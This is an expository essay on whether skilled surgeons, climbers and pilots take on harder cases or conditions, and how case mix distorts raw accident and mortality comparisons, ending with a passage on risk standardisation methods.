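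Experienced surgeons may also take harder operations without taking sicker patients. *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes* (Weininger, Mori and colleagues, 2020) compared New York surgeons with at least ten years in practice to newer surgeons on bypass operations and on heart valve operations, which are about twice as deadly. The median experienced surgeon did about 1.4 times as many bypasses as the median newer surgeon, but 2.5 times as many valve operations. The two groups had the same risk-adjusted death rate on bypasses, 1.3%, but on valves the rate was 4.0% for newer surgeons and 2.9% for experienced ones. The difference on valves could be due to chance, since only 28 newer surgeons did valve operations, but a fuller analysis that adjusted for each surgeon's number of operations also found worse results in the early years.

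The Japanese figures separate hard operations from risky patients more clearly. *Surgical Experience Disparity Between Male and Female Surgeons in Japan* (Kono, Isozumi and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,147,068 planned operations of six kinds, from removing an appendix to removing the head of the pancreas. The two hardest kinds made up 5% of the operations done by surgeons in their fifth year after registration, and 18% in their twentieth. The share was still about 18% among surgeons with 30 to 39 years' experience, so there is no sign of the late-career retreat that Han and Guidry found. The share of high-risk patients, however, stayed between 20% and 30% at every level of experience after the first two years, so looking only at patient risk would have missed the shift to harder operations. The patient-risk figures exclude appendix and gallbladder operations, for which there were no mortality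 figures.

### New surgeons and emergencies

The clearest evidence against the claim comes from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Penn LDI's *A National Comparison of Operative Outcomes of New and Experienced Surgeons* (2019), a brief from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describes a study comparing new and experienced general and orthopaedic surgeons between 2009 and 2013. New surgeons were in their first three years of independent practice, and experienced ones had at least ten years. The researchers paired 1,820 new surgeons with experienced surgeons at the same hospitals and drew ten patients at random from each new surgeon.

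The new surgeons had harder cases. Of their patients, 53.9% were emergency admissions and 25.8% were 85 or older, compared with 25.8% and 16.3% of the experienced surgeons' patients. Knee replacements, which are usually planned and fairly safe, made up only 16.8% of the new surgeons' work, compared with 47.5% of the experienced surgeons' work.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers compared the same group of new surgeons' patients with successive groups of experienced surgeons' patients, each a closer match than the last.

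| Experienced surgeons' patients matched on | Deaths within 30 days, new surgeons | Deaths within 30 days, experienced surgeons | Extra odds of death with a new surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and year | 6.2% | 4.5% | 42% |
| Also type of operation | 6.2% | 5.1% | 24% |
| Also emergency admission | 6.2% | 5.6% | 12% |
| Also the patient's other risks | 6.2% | 5.9% | 6% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance, so most of the original gap came from differences between the patients. If we use experience as a measure of skill, *b* is negative here, because surgeons treat easier cases as they improve. Their raw death rates would then exaggerate how much they had learned.

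New surgeons may still be slightly less safe than experienced ones. The final figure is consistent with anything from 3% lower odds of death to 16% higher, and the new surgeons' patients spent longer under anaesthetic even after matching. Kelz, Niknam and colleagues (2020), in *Duty Hour Reform and the Outcomes of Patients Treated by New Surgeons*, applied the same method to operations between 1999 and 2003. They found 13% higher odds of death with new surgeons after full matching, a statistically significant difference. The results for the two periods did not differ significantly, so new surgeons' patients most likely had slightly higher odds of death in both.

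New surgeons probably get more of the patients most likely to die because they have few referrals of their own. A family doctor arranging a knee replacement has months to find a surgeon with a good reputation, but an 88-year-old woman with a blocked bowel gets whoever is on call. If new surgeons do more than their share of on-call shifts, they will treat more of these high-risk patients.

### When a senior surgeon joins the operation

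Some hospitals let a junior surgeon operate but send a senior one to help with the worst cases. *The Critical Transition in Surgical Experience* (Chaochankit, Noonpradej and colleagues, 2025) followed one Thai surgeon through 1,123 operations in the surgeon's first five years of independent practice. When a senior colleague joined, 6 of 132 patients (4.5%) died in hospital, compared with 7 of 796 (0.9%) when the surgeon operated alone and 2 of 195 (1.0%) when a junior colleague joined.

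Patients were about five times as likely to die when a senior surgeon was there to help. The hospital had chosen the team beforehand, partly based on how complex it expected the operation to be. High-risk operations made up 18% of those with a senior colleague and 4% of those the surgeon did alone. Mortality was still higher with a second surgeon after the researchers adjusted for several signs of difficulty. But they had only 15 deaths to analyse, so the adjustment can't have been precise, and the schedulers presumably knew things about the patients that weren't in the records.

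The same surgeon's record over time is a rare look at one person improving while the work changes. The rate of serious complications was 12.1% in the first year, then 7%, 11.3%, 2%, 8% and 6% in the next five. Chaochankit and colleagues attribute the later rises to greater independence and harder cases. They may be right, but only 79 patients had serious complications in the whole period, so chance alone could move the rate several points from year to year.

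British hip fracture patients show the same effect on a larger scale. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,523 patients at 77 hospitals. Consultants, who have finished their training, did 12,702 of the operations, and residents, who are still training, did 11,365. In each group, 12.5% of patients died within four months.

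Harder work could produce a tie like this, and Goh and colleagues suspect that consultants operated on the sickest patients. Their figures give that only limited support. About 15% of patients in both groups were in the two worst grades of a standard five-grade scale of health before surgery, and the residents' patients were slightly older and more often had kidney failure or cognitive impairment. If the consultants had harder patients, the difference was mostly in things nobody recorded. Alternatively, four-month survival after a broken hip may depend much more on the patient than on the surgeon, in which case we would expect a tie anyway.

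Selection is easier to see among the residents. When residents operated without a consultant in the room, 11% of their patients were in the two worst health grades, compared with 16% when a consultant was there. The unsupervised residents' patients needed another operation less often (1.7% against 3.3%) and had less acute kidney injury (1.8% against 5.0%). Both differences remained after adjustment. A consultant's presence is unlikely to cause kidney injury, so the adjustment probably missed part of what made the supervised residents' patients riskier.

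A smaller study, *Effect of Weekend Admission on Hip Fracture Mortality*, also hints that consultants get difficult cases. About 20.9% of their operations took place after a delay of more than 48 hours, against 15.5% of other surgeons' operations, and one reason to delay surgery is that the patient is too ill for it. Even so, 22.1% of the consultants' patients had died within a year, against 27.9% of the others'. Nearly a third of the patients had unknown outcomes, so this gap is weak evidence in either direction.

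A training programme for pancreatic surgery in Dresden deliberately gave novices easier cases, with an expert supervising throughout, for at least their first 20 operations. After that, supervision decreased and the cases got harder. Krautz, Haase and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,281 operations there in *The impact of surgical experience and frequency of practice on perioperative outcomes*. In-hospital mortality was nearly the same for novices (2.7%) and surgeons who had done more than 90 operations (2.8%), but it was 5.5% for surgeons doing their 21st to 90th.

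The novices' 2.7% death rate more plausibly reflects novices operating alongside an expert than surgeons getting worse before they get better. Losing the supervisor probably mattered more than the difficulty of the cases, because the middle group still had about twice the odds of death after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, year and type of operation. However, the novice figure is based on only six deaths.

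Being called in to help can also directly damage a senior surgeon's record. *Impact of surgeon caseload, case mix, and team composition on gender disparities* (Blohm, LoMartire and colleagues, 2026) covers 150,509 gallbladder removals in Sweden, where patients can't choose their surgeon. More experienced surgeons injured the bile duct more often, a rare but serious accident. Among men, the adjusted rate was 0.32% for surgeons with less than three years' experience, 0.38% for three to eight years, and 0.52% for more than eight. Among women, it rose from 0.19% to 0.32% and then stayed there.

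The researchers suggest that experienced surgeons had more complex cases, or took over after someone else had caused the injury. In the second case, the registry may have listed the consultant who came to repair the duct as the lead surgeon. If so, part of the rise comes from a record-keeping error rather than from difficulty or skill.

The analysis also controlled for the number of gallbladders each surgeon had removed. An experienced surgeon with the same total as a newer one must have averaged fewer per year, so the rise could partly reflect lack of practice. In Dresden, when surgeons had done at least three pancreatic operations in the previous six weeks, their patients had about half the odds of dying, regardless of the surgeon's experience. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, a review of gallbladder studies, cites one in which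 surgeons with more than 80 operations had 44% lower odds of injuring a bile duct than those with fewer than 20.

### Who chooses the surgeon

Riskier patients are most likely to reach better surgeons when someone has time to choose and knows who is good. According to *Aligning perspectives*, an international survey, a professional position statement supports sending patients with thyroid cancer or autoimmune thyroid disease to surgeons who do many such operations. Riskier hernia patients also seem to go to busier surgeons. In *Does surgeon volume matter in the outcome of endoscopic inguinal hernia repair?*, 16.0% of patients had other serious illnesses when their surgeon did at least 25 repairs a year, compared with 10.9% when their surgeon did fewer. The busier surgeons also repaired more large hernias.

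Patients who reach a specialised unit have already been sorted, so its more expert surgeons may not get much harder cases than their colleagues. *Does surgeon or hospital volume influence outcome in dedicated colorectal units?* found no relation in Vienna between how many operations surgeons did and how many other illnesses their patients had. However, it divided surgeons at five operations a year, which may be too low to separate experts from everyone else. *A Multifactorial Model to Predict the Surgical Complexity of Lung Resection* found that complex operations made up 43% of junior consultants' work and 42% of senior consultants', but it included only 65 operations.

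Emergencies leave little time to match patients to surgeons. The Thai surgeon usually had to manage them without senior help. They made up 17% of the operations that surgeon did alone, but only 9% of those done with a senior colleague. A hospital can therefore give its harder planned operations to experienced surgeons while its night rota leaves difficult emergencies to newer ones. Whether experienced surgeons treat the harder patients overall depends on how much of each kind of work the hospital does. Because the new surgeons in the Medicare comparison treated so many emergencies, its results would be expected to differ from those of a study of planned operations.

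Even a committee with time to choose a surgeon may consider things other than difficulty. Haverty, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Assignment to More Senior Pediatric Cardiac Surgeons Following Socioeconomic Status*, studied 2,775 children who had heart surgery in Washington, DC. Except in emergencies, a committee assigned the surgeon, and a senior surgeon had the final say. The most dangerous operations made up 5.2% of the two most senior surgeons' cases and 5.8% of their colleagues'. The two senior surgeons operated on 48% of the children from better-off neighbourhoods and 29% of those from poorer ones. Their patients died about as often as their colleagues' patients (5.6% against 5.1%) but, after statistical adjustment, had fewer major complications.

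In Japan, department heads allocate the operations, and women get fewer of the hard ones. Kono and colleagues found that women performed 9.8% of appendix removals but 2.6% of operations to remove the head of the pancreas. Part of the gap exists because fewer senior surgeons are women, but men did more of the hard operations at every level of experience. If seniority, sex or a family's connections help decide which surgeon treats which patient, the difficulty of a surgeon's cases will be only weakly related to the surgeon's skill.

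Fear of a bad published record may make good surgeons refuse the sickest patients. But trainees interviewed for *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* said it also discouraged inexperienced surgeons from attempting operations beyond their ability, which leaves those cases to experienced colleagues.

The two large studies of bypass surgery, Glance's and the one of 336 surgeons, may both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Glance's found that sicker patients in New York tended to have surgeons with better O/E ratios. In the second study, neither patients' expected risk nor surgeons' O/E ratios varied much with years in practice. If a surgeon with 25 years' experience is on average no better at bypasses than one with eight, then doctors who send sick patients to good surgeons will send them to surgeons at every level of experience,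 and comparing surgeons by experience would miss the pattern. The Medicare result is also less damaging to the claim, because new and experienced surgeons differed little in skill after matching, so referring doctors had little difference to act on.

A better test would measure skill without using patients' deaths, then check whether the most skilled surgeons had the riskiest patients. This seems feasible; Krautz and colleagues cite a study of weight-loss surgery that rated surgeons' skill and found that the more skilled surgeons' patients had fewer complications. With such ratings, an error in the risk model could no longer make surgeons look more skilled just because they took very sick patients.

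## Climbers, pilots and the conditions they choose

Surgeons mostly operate on patients referred by other doctors, but climbers usually pick their own routes, and private pilots decide for themselves whether the weather is good enough to fly. If skilled people look for harder work, it should be easiest to see in these two groups. The familiar account is that experts choose harder conditions and the extra difficulty offsets their extra skill, so their risk per attempt stays about the same, as Wilde's theory of a target level of risk would predict. There is decent evidence that experts choose harder conditions, but very little that their risk stays the same, because hardly anyone has counted accidents per climb or per flight for people of different skill.

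### Injuries among stronger climbers

Stronger climbers report more injuries. In *Underfueled and overloaded*, a survey, 35.3% of advanced and elite climbers had a current injury, compared with 20.6% of beginners and intermediates. *Risk factors and injury prevention strategies for overuse injuries in adult climbers*, a systematic review, found 21 studies of how injuries vary with climbing intensity, which researchers usually measure by grade. In 19 of them, higher intensity was associated with more injury.

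Most of these injuries are probably overuse injuries, which come from repeated small strains rather than a single event. A climber whose finger tendon becomes sore after a winter of training can't say which climb caused it, so we can't infer much about risk per attempt from the number of such injuries. If they were accidents, they would suggest that *b* is above 1 for climbers, because harder routes would be adding more risk than skill removes.

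*Risk factors for injury in sport climbing and bouldering* (Woollings, McKay and Emery, 2015) reviews 19 studies. Sport climbers clip their rope to permanent bolts in the rock, while boulderers climb without a rope, close to the ground and above crash mats. One of the studies, by Backe and colleagues (2008), recorded 208 injuries among Swedish climbers in about 50,000 hours of climbing. Accidents caused only 14 of these injuries, and overuse caused the other 194.

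Wright and colleagues (2001), also in the review, asked 295 climbers at indoor walls about overuse injuries only. Those who led harder routes had more of them, and the association was very unlikely to be due to chance. A leader clips the rope to each bolt on the way up and can fall some distance, whereas a climber on a top rope hangs from an anchor above and barely falls. But leading by itself made no significant difference, which fits an injury caused by pulling hard on small holds. These results don't show how often climbers have accidents.

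How much people climb also affects how often they get injured. If the stronger climbers in *Underfueled and overloaded* climbed about twice as many hours as the weaker ones, the same injury rate per hour could produce the whole gap between 20.6% and 35.3%. Two studies in the Woollings review used a score that multiplies a climber's average grade by the number of days climbed in a year. Climbers with high scores had more injuries in both studies, but a high score can mean hard climbing or just frequent climbing.

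Jones, Milligan and Johnson argue in *The Role of Self-Efficacy in the Antecedents of Climbing Related Injury* that confidence may affect accidents and overuse injuries in opposite ways. Confident climbers cope better with stress and so may have fewer accidents, but their success encourages them to keep training hard, which may lead to more overuse injuries. The argument is based on earlier findings and a general model of sports injury, and they did not test it on injury records. If they are right, counting both kinds of injury together could hide an improvement in safety.

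### Injury rates per hour

Woollings and colleagues list a few injury rates per hour of climbing, from which the Swedish figure for accidents alone can also be calculated.

| Climbers | Injuries counted | Injuries per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Swedish Climbing Association | All, including overuse | 4.2 |
| The same Swedish climbers | Accidents only | 0.28 |
| Sport climbers in a survey of 1,962 people | Accidents only | 0.2 |
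| Visitors to one indoor wall | Accidents needing immediate medical help | 0.02 |
| World Cup competitors | Accidents reported to the event doctor | 0.74 |

The World Cup rate is the only one for a group made up entirely of expert climbers. It is 37 times the rate at the indoor wall, but the indoor figure counts only injuries serious enough for staff to call an ambulance, while the World Cup figure includes much smaller injuries reported to a competition doctor. The World Cup rate is also based on only five injuries.

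The competitors' injury rate in lead climbing was 0.29 per 1,000 hours, close to the 0.2 for ordinary sport climbers. This is consistent with a flat accident rate, but given the number of hours, 0.29 works out to a single injury, so one more would have doubled it.

None of these rates compares climbers of different grades using the same definition of injury, so they cannot show whether accidents per hour rise, fall or stay level as climbers improve. *Risk factors and injury prevention strategies for overuse injuries in adult climbers* mentions that intermediate ice climbers were more likely to have injuries over a winter season than advanced ones, which counts against a flat rate. The review suggests that the intermediates had more accidents because they were less skilled, and that this pattern is probably specific to ice climbing.

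### Harder routes and more dangerous routes

Contrary to the familiar story, a harder route is not always more dangerous, and British climbing grades distinguish difficulty from danger. A climber who falls on a steep, well-bolted route may drop through empty air until the rope stops her, while an easier route at a lower angle can have ledges for her to hit. *Know the Ropes* (Karr, 2025), an analysis for the American Alpine Club, describes a leader who fell 20 feet on a moderate route in North Carolina when a piece of protection he had placed in the rock pulled out. There was a ledge below, and he broke his ankle and several ribs.

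A climber can therefore become much better and attempt much harder routes without facing worse falls. She may well fall more often, though, because people climbing at their limit fall a lot. Jones and colleagues' 2008 survey of 201 British climbers, included in the Woollings review, gives this some support. People who led harder sport routes had more injuries from falls, and the odds rose by a factor of 1.47. In traditional climbing, where leaders place their own protection, those who led higher grades had more overuse injuries, but the review lists no such link with falls. That is surprising if difficulty makes climbing dangerous, since falls in traditional climbing are usually more serious.

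Hasler and colleagues (2012) came closer to comparing attempts. Their study of 113 climbers compared those who came to a Swiss emergency department after an accident with climbers who were uninjured. The difficulty of the route made no significant difference to the odds of injury. Climbers who had never tried the route had 2.7 times the odds of injury, so familiarity with a route may matter more than its grade. A grade also leaves out some of what makes an unfamiliar route hard. Karr describes a man who climbed 5.12, an advanced American grade, in the gym and chose an outdoor route with the same grade. He drifted off the route, missed a clip, fell upside down and hit his head.

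Hasler and colleagues also found that climbers with one to ten years' experience had about five times the odds of injury of those with less than a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to nearly 18. Climbers with more than ten years did not differ significantly from the beginners. They may have improved enough to offset the harder routes they attempt, which would give a tie like the one between the novice and the expert. Or beginners may climb on top ropes with an instructor watching, much as Dresden's novice pancreatic surgeons operated alongside an expert. With only 113 climbers in the study, the tie could also be due to chance.

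### Which risks climbers accept

Most climbers don't seem to want danger for its own sake. Medical Xpress' *Do rock climbers seek out high-risk climbs?* (2018) reports on a study of 90 climbers' trips to 32 sites in Sicily. The researchers treated risk and difficulty as separate factors. They rated the risk at each site by the distance between bolts, because a climber can fall more than twice the distance to the last bolt. Climbers preferred sites with less risk, more routes, better scenery and a lower typical difficulty.

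This is good evidence against the idea that climbers are thrill-seekers, at least for those of moderate ability, who made up most of the sample. It is weaker evidence about how climbers change as they improve, since the reported results don't compare strong climbers with weak ones. Climbers who prefer well-bolted sites may also still have a target level of risk, since they could use the extra safety to try bolder routes.

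Confidence seems to make climbers bolder. Jones, Milligan and Johnson cite research by Llewellyn and colleagues (2008), who found that more confident climbers attempted harder routes, climbed more often and took more risk. Another survey, of 116 climbers, also linked confidence to greater risk-taking. In that survey, sensation seeking and impulsivity were only weakly associated with risk-taking, and in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. These findings support the first half of the familiar story, although confidence isn't the same as skill. They don't show whether the bolder climbers had more accidents.

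Free soloists, who climb without a rope, show more clearly how much difficulty people accept when a fall would probably kill them. In *Risk Taking and Ethics in Rock Climbers*, Gonzalez and Conroy (2016) compared six soloists' hardest routes with and without a rope. American climbing grades start at 5.0. From 5.10 on, each number is divided into four letter grades, a to d. The last column counts each number up to 5.9, and each letter grade after that, as one step.

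| Hardest route with a rope | Hardest free solo | Steps between them |
|---|---|---|
| 5.10d | 5.9 | 4 |
| 5.11a | 5.6 | 8 |
| 5.11a | 5.7 | 7 |
| 5.12d | 5.7 | 14 |
| 5.12d | 5.10a | 11 |
| 5.13a | 5.11d | 5 |

All six soloed well below their limit. They evidently accepted a much smaller chance of falling when a fall would be fatal than when the rope would catch them. The strongest climber also did the hardest solo, so difficulty rose with skill to some extent. But if all six accepted the same risk of falling when soloing, we would expect the gap between their two grades to be roughly constant, and it ranges from 4 to 14 steps. The steps aren't equal units of difficulty and there are only six climbers, so this is only weak evidence that they accepted different risks.

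Gonzalez and Conroy also interviewed 14 climbers about how their risk-taking had changed over time. Four said they now took more risks in climbing, for reasons that included greater confidence in their ability and a better understanding of the dangers. Gonzalez and Conroy conclude that risk-taking does not increase with skill, but their figures compare climbing level with willingness to take risks in other parts of life, such as money, health and social situations. Those figures can't show whether better climbers take more risk on rock.

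### Accident reports without a denominator

The American Alpine Club has published reports of climbing accidents for more than 75 years. Karr found that experienced climbers suffered 43% of the accidents reported since 1948. That share depends on how much of the climbing they did. If they accounted for 20% of all days spent climbing, their risk per day would be three times everyone else's. If they accounted for 60%, their risk would be half everyone else's.

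Nobody knows the true share, because regular climbers can't be counted when climbing is mostly an unorganised pastime, as Grønhaug, Saeterbakken and colleagues (2025) say in *Injuries, injury prevention and training in climbing*. The same difficulty affects smaller figures in Karr's analysis. In 2023, all 13 reported accidents in which protection pulled out involved cams, spring-loaded devices that grip the inside of a crack. Climbers may place cams carelessly, as Karr suggests, or they may just use a lot of them.

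Several of the experienced climbers in Karr's accident examples got into trouble on easy tasks. One man in Alberta had abseiled hundreds of times before he loaded the rope into his device incorrectly and fell 15 to 20 metres. A 59-year-old in Kentucky died on his third attempt of the day at a 5.12b route, after he failed to finish his knot and his partner didn't check it. Abseiling mistakes, slips and poor route-finding on the way down make up nearly 30% of serious incidents in some years.

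Karr attributes many such accidents to familiarity. Someone who has skipped a check a hundred times without consequences stops feeling that the check matters. This suggests a different reason why an expert's accident rate might stay flat. An expert ties in and abseils on every kind of route, so the risk of forgetting a step needn't depend on the grade. If experts become less careful with these easy tasks as their skill on rock improves, the two changes could cancel out even if they don't climb harder routes. But without a count of all the knots and abseils that went well, nobody can tell whether experts make these mistakes at a higher rate than beginners or have just had more opportunities.

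### Pilots in the same weather

Researchers studying pilots have found a way to work around the missing denominator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, was worried about private flying in cloud and poor visibility. Accidents in such weather made up only 6% of the total in private and other small-scale flying but, according to the NTSB, more than a quarter of the deaths.

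The NTSB's *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents* compares 72 accidents, which investigators studied between August 2003 and April 2004, with 135 other flights. Each of these flights was in similar weather, within 30 miles and 30 minutes of an accident, and matched the accident aircraft in flight rules and in number and type of engines. Visual flight rules require pilots to stay where they can see, while instrument flight rules let qualified pilots fly through cloud. The investigators traced the instrument flights with tracking software and found the visual ones by contacting nearby airports. Every pilot they approached agreed to an interview.

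This design removes the difference in case mix due to weather, because the pilots who crashed and those who didn't were flying through much the same conditions.

Turner, a flight instructor who writes about aviation safety, reports that 68% of the accident pilots had an instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud, compared with 51% of all active pilots. Per pilot, those with the rating were therefore about twice as likely to have one of these accidents as those without it. But an even larger share of the pilots who flew safely through the same weather had the rating. In the same weather, then, rated pilots were less likely to crash, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

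Both results would follow if rated pilots had half the risk on each flight in poor weather but made four times as many such flights. They may make some of the extra flights because they fly more in general, rather than because they accept worse weather. Still, this is the best evidence in either sport or aviation that qualified people spend more of their time in hard conditions, and that comparisons that ignore those conditions can make them look less safe.

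An employer or a customer may have influenced some of the pilots' decisions to fly, since a third of the safe flights and 17% of the accident flights were for pay. Paid pilots have more training and supervision, which could help explain their better record.

The matching does not make the flights identical. *Understanding the Human Factors Associated With Visual Flight Rules* (Detwiler, Holcomb and colleagues, 2008) reports that the NTSB found flights of more than 300 nautical miles were 4.7 times as likely to end in an accident as flights of 50 or less. The weather has more time to change during a longer flight, and the pilot may be under more pressure to arrive.

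The design also can't show who decides to fly, since all the pilots in it had already taken off. Most pilots without an instrument rating probably stay on the ground when the forecast is poor. Those who fly anyway may be bolder than other unrated pilots, so part of the rating's apparent benefit could come from differences in caution rather than skill.

Matching on flight rules may have the opposite effect. Pilots need an instrument rating to fly under instrument rules, so comparing flights under those rules provides almost no evidence about the rating's effect. The evidence must come mainly from visual flights, which pilots make both with and without the rating. This comparison leaves out the rating's main advantage, which is that a pilot can legally fly through cloud instead of trying to avoid it.

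### Hours in the air

The rating was associated with fewer accidents, but it is unclear whether experience was. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005) reports that the two groups of pilots did not differ significantly in total flight hours or years as a pilot. Under the familiar explanation, in which harder conditions offset greater skill, the groups should have differed, because more skilled pilots should have fewer accidents when everyone flies in the same weather.

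One answer is that there were too few accidents to detect the difference. Turner reports that the accident pilots averaged 1,300 total hours and the others 2,270, a gap in the expected direction. But a few pilots with very long careers can raise an average a lot. When the investigators sorted all the pilots into four bands, from under 500 hours to over 3,000, the difference was not significant. They also had trouble getting accurate hours, which would have made a real effect harder to detect.

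The NTSB also used a statistical model to estimate the effects of nine factors at once. The instrument rating remained important, while flight hours had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because pilots must fly many hours to earn the rating. Some of any benefit from those hours comes through the rating, and adjusting for the rating removes that part.

Flight hours are a poor measure of skill. A survey of private pilots cited by the NTSB tested their knowledge of weather and found that those with more hours knew no more than others with the same certificate. The survey concluded that pilots generally need formal training to learn about weather. Official test results measure skill more directly, and Turner reports that accident pilots had passed 84% of their practical flying tests, compared with 95% for the other pilots. However, the practical test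 result was no longer significant in the model with nine factors.

Pilots who learned to fly after 25 had 3.4 to 4.8 times the accident risk of those who learned earlier. The NTSB doubts that ageing was the reason, and suggests that people who start young often want a career in aviation, which brings more training and oversight. This resembles the finding that New York heart surgeons' years in practice predicted little about their results.

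Outside the matched study, risk does not seem to stay flat over a pilot's whole career. In *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, Knecht (2015) fitted curves to American accident data for private pilots with and without an instrument rating. The curves suggest that risk may stay relatively high well beyond 2,000 flight hours before falling to a steady level. Because they are based only on hours, the level part could mean either that pilots have stopped improving or that they are still improving but flying in worse conditions.

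Knecht was responding to a popular claim by the aviation writer Paul Craig, who called 50 to 350 flight hours "the killing zone" because many fatal accidents happen in that range. Detwiler and colleagues found that nearly a third of the pilots in fatal accidents after flying visually into cloud were in this range. As with Karr's 43%, we can't tell whether these pilots are in more danger without knowing what share of such flights they make.

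### Flying visually into cloud

Some of the deadliest weather accidents happen when a pilot flying under visual rules enters cloud, often by continuing as the weather worsens. Without a visible horizon, many become disoriented and lose control. Detwiler and colleagues compared 609 such accidents between 1990 and 2004 with 18,528 other accidents in private and small-scale flying.

| | Visual flight into cloud | Other accidents |
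|---|---|---|
| Median total flight hours | 731 | 758 |
| Median hours in command | 408 | 621 |
| Pilots with an instrument rating for aeroplanes | 33% | 46% |
| Accidents that killed someone | 80% | 19% |

The pilots who had accidents after flying into cloud had almost the same total hours as the other group, but they had about a third fewer hours in command and were less likely to have an instrument rating. If experienced pilots got into trouble mainly because they took on worse weather, we might have expected the pilots in the cloud accidents to be the more experienced group.

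Much of this follows from the way the accidents were defined. A pilot with the rating would normally fly through cloud under instrument rules, and an accident on that flight would fall into the other group. The table therefore shows who flies into cloud under the wrong rules, not who flies in bad weather. It also includes only pilots who crashed, so it gives no rate for either group. Student pilots also complicate the comparison. They were 10% of the pilots in other accidents but only 2% of those who flew into cloud, probably because an instructor decides when a student may fly.

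Poor decisions seem to have mattered at least as much as poor flying in the cloud accidents. Investigators recorded a rule violation in 77% of them, most often because the pilot had continued into cloud, and overconfidence in only about 4%. The real figure for overconfidence may be higher, because investigators can't easily judge the state of mind of a pilot who has died, but the records contain little evidence that pilots fly into cloud because they have become too sure of their skill.

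None of these studies gives accidents per hour in poor weather for pilots of different skill. The matched flights come closest, and they suggest that trained pilots are safer in the same weather but fly in poor weather more often. It is still unknown whether the two effects cancel out, leaving a pilot's risk per flight unchanged as she improves.

### When the captain is flying

An airline flight has two pilots, the captain and the less senior first officer, and either can fly the plane. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (NTSB, 1994) examined 37 serious accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the NTSB had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them.

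How surprising this is depends on how often captains fly. If captains and first officers split the flying equally, we would expect the captain to be at the controls in about 18 or 19 of the 37 accidents, and 30 would almost never happen by chance. A flight would then be more than four times as likely to end in one of these accidents when the captain was flying. But if captains do 70% of the flying, we would expect 26, and 30 or more would happen by chance about one time in ten. We can't tell from the accident figures alone which split is closer to the truth.

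If captains were over-represented in accidents, one explanation would be that they take the hard landings. A captain might let the first officer fly on a clear afternoon but take the controls at night in a storm. The captain's higher accident rate would then come from case mix, like the death rate of the Thai patients whose surgeon had a senior colleague's help. Captains might also take over after something has gone wrong, just as a consultant may repair an injury another surgeon has caused.

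The other explanation is that first officers are reluctant to correct a captain. A captain has the authority to point out a mistake or take over when the first officer is flying, but a nervous first officer may say nothing when the captain makes a mistake. Flights could then be more dangerous with the captain flying, even in identical weather and although the captain is the better pilot. Adjusting for the difficulty of the landing would not remove this difference, because it would come from how the two work together.

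Several of the NTSB's findings fit this second explanation. In 31 of the 37 accidents, one pilot failed to notice or challenge the other's error. Most often, the unchallenged error was a captain's failure to make a necessary decision, such as abandoning a landing. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which this was known, the two pilots were on their first day of flying together.

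These findings are less conclusive than they seem, because the NTSB chose accidents in which the crew had made serious mistakes. If the other pilot had caught the mistake in time, the accident usually would not have happened, so unchallenged errors would be common in this sample even if first officers normally spoke up. To know whether silence was unusual, researchers would need to observe how often first officers challenge captains on flights that end safely.

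The two explanations could both be true, and the matched-flight design could help separate them. For each accident, researchers could look at other airline flights that landed at the same airport in the same weather, and record which pilot was flying. If captains were flying just as often on the safe flights, the difficulty of the landings would explain their share of the accidents. If captains were flying less often on the safe flights, difficulty would not fully explain their share, and the silence of first officers would be the obvious explanation to test next.

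## Comparing people who do different work

The NTSB matched each crash with safe flights in the same weather, so it could compare pilots without estimating how dangerous the weather was. Most researchers who want to estimate like-for-like risk can't match cases this way. They have to sort tasks by difficulty, predict how an average performer would have done on them, find a setting where tasks are assigned at random, or measure skill without using accidents. Researchers who only want to forecast net risk don't need to adjust for task difficulty.

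### Sorting tasks by difficulty

The most direct method is stratification, which sorts attempts into bands of similar difficulty and compares failure rates within each band. The novice fails 2% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while the expert fails 1% and 5%. To get a single figure for each person, the researcher applies both sets of rates to the same workload, which is called direct standardisation. On 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the novice would fail 6% of the total and the expert 3%.

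Real patients differ in far more ways than whether they are easy or hard to treat. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) analysed about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using a model that sorted patients into more than 5,000 combinations of age, diagnosis and other characteristics. Every hospital lacked patients in some of these combinations.

A comparison can reverse when one side has no cases in a band. In an example Nicholl and colleagues invented, one hospital's death rate is 20% higher than another's for both adults and elderly people, but the first hospital admits no children. Weighting each age group by its share of patients nationally gives 12 deaths per 100 admissions at the first hospital and 15 at the second, because the missing children add nothing to the first hospital's total. Scaling up the first hospital's remaining weights so they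 add up to 100% raises its figure to 16, which is 7% higher than the second's. Comparing only adults and elderly people gives the correct 20%, but doesn't show how the first hospital would do with children.

They solve this by estimating each patient's risk of death and sorting patients by that risk alone, into about ten bands. An older person having a planned operation and a younger one arriving as an emergency can share a band if they are equally likely to die. With so few bands, nearly every hospital has patients in all of them. Two of the eight English hospitals that looked worst under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under this one.

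A researcher can also match each attempt with similar attempts by other people. *Indirect Standardization Matching* compared each patient at a chosen hospital with the 10 most similar patients from 619 other hospitals. The Medicare researchers who compared new and experienced surgeons also used matching, and most of the gap in death rates disappeared as the matches got closer. But when a patient is unlike anyone treated elsewhere, the researcher has to accept a poor match or drop the patient. The patients most likely to be dropped are the unusual ones whom only experts treat.

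### Observed and expected failures

An O/E ratio, which Glance and colleagues used to rate New York's heart surgeons, can compare people who did different tasks. It divides a person's observed failures by their expected failures. To get the expected failures, the researcher applies the average failure rate at each level of difficulty to the tasks that person did. These rates usually come from a statistical model fitted to everyone's records. A ratio above 1 means the person did worse than average for tasks of that difficulty.

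Suppose the average failure rates are 1.5% on easy tasks and 7.5% on hard ones, halfway between the novice's rates and the expert's.

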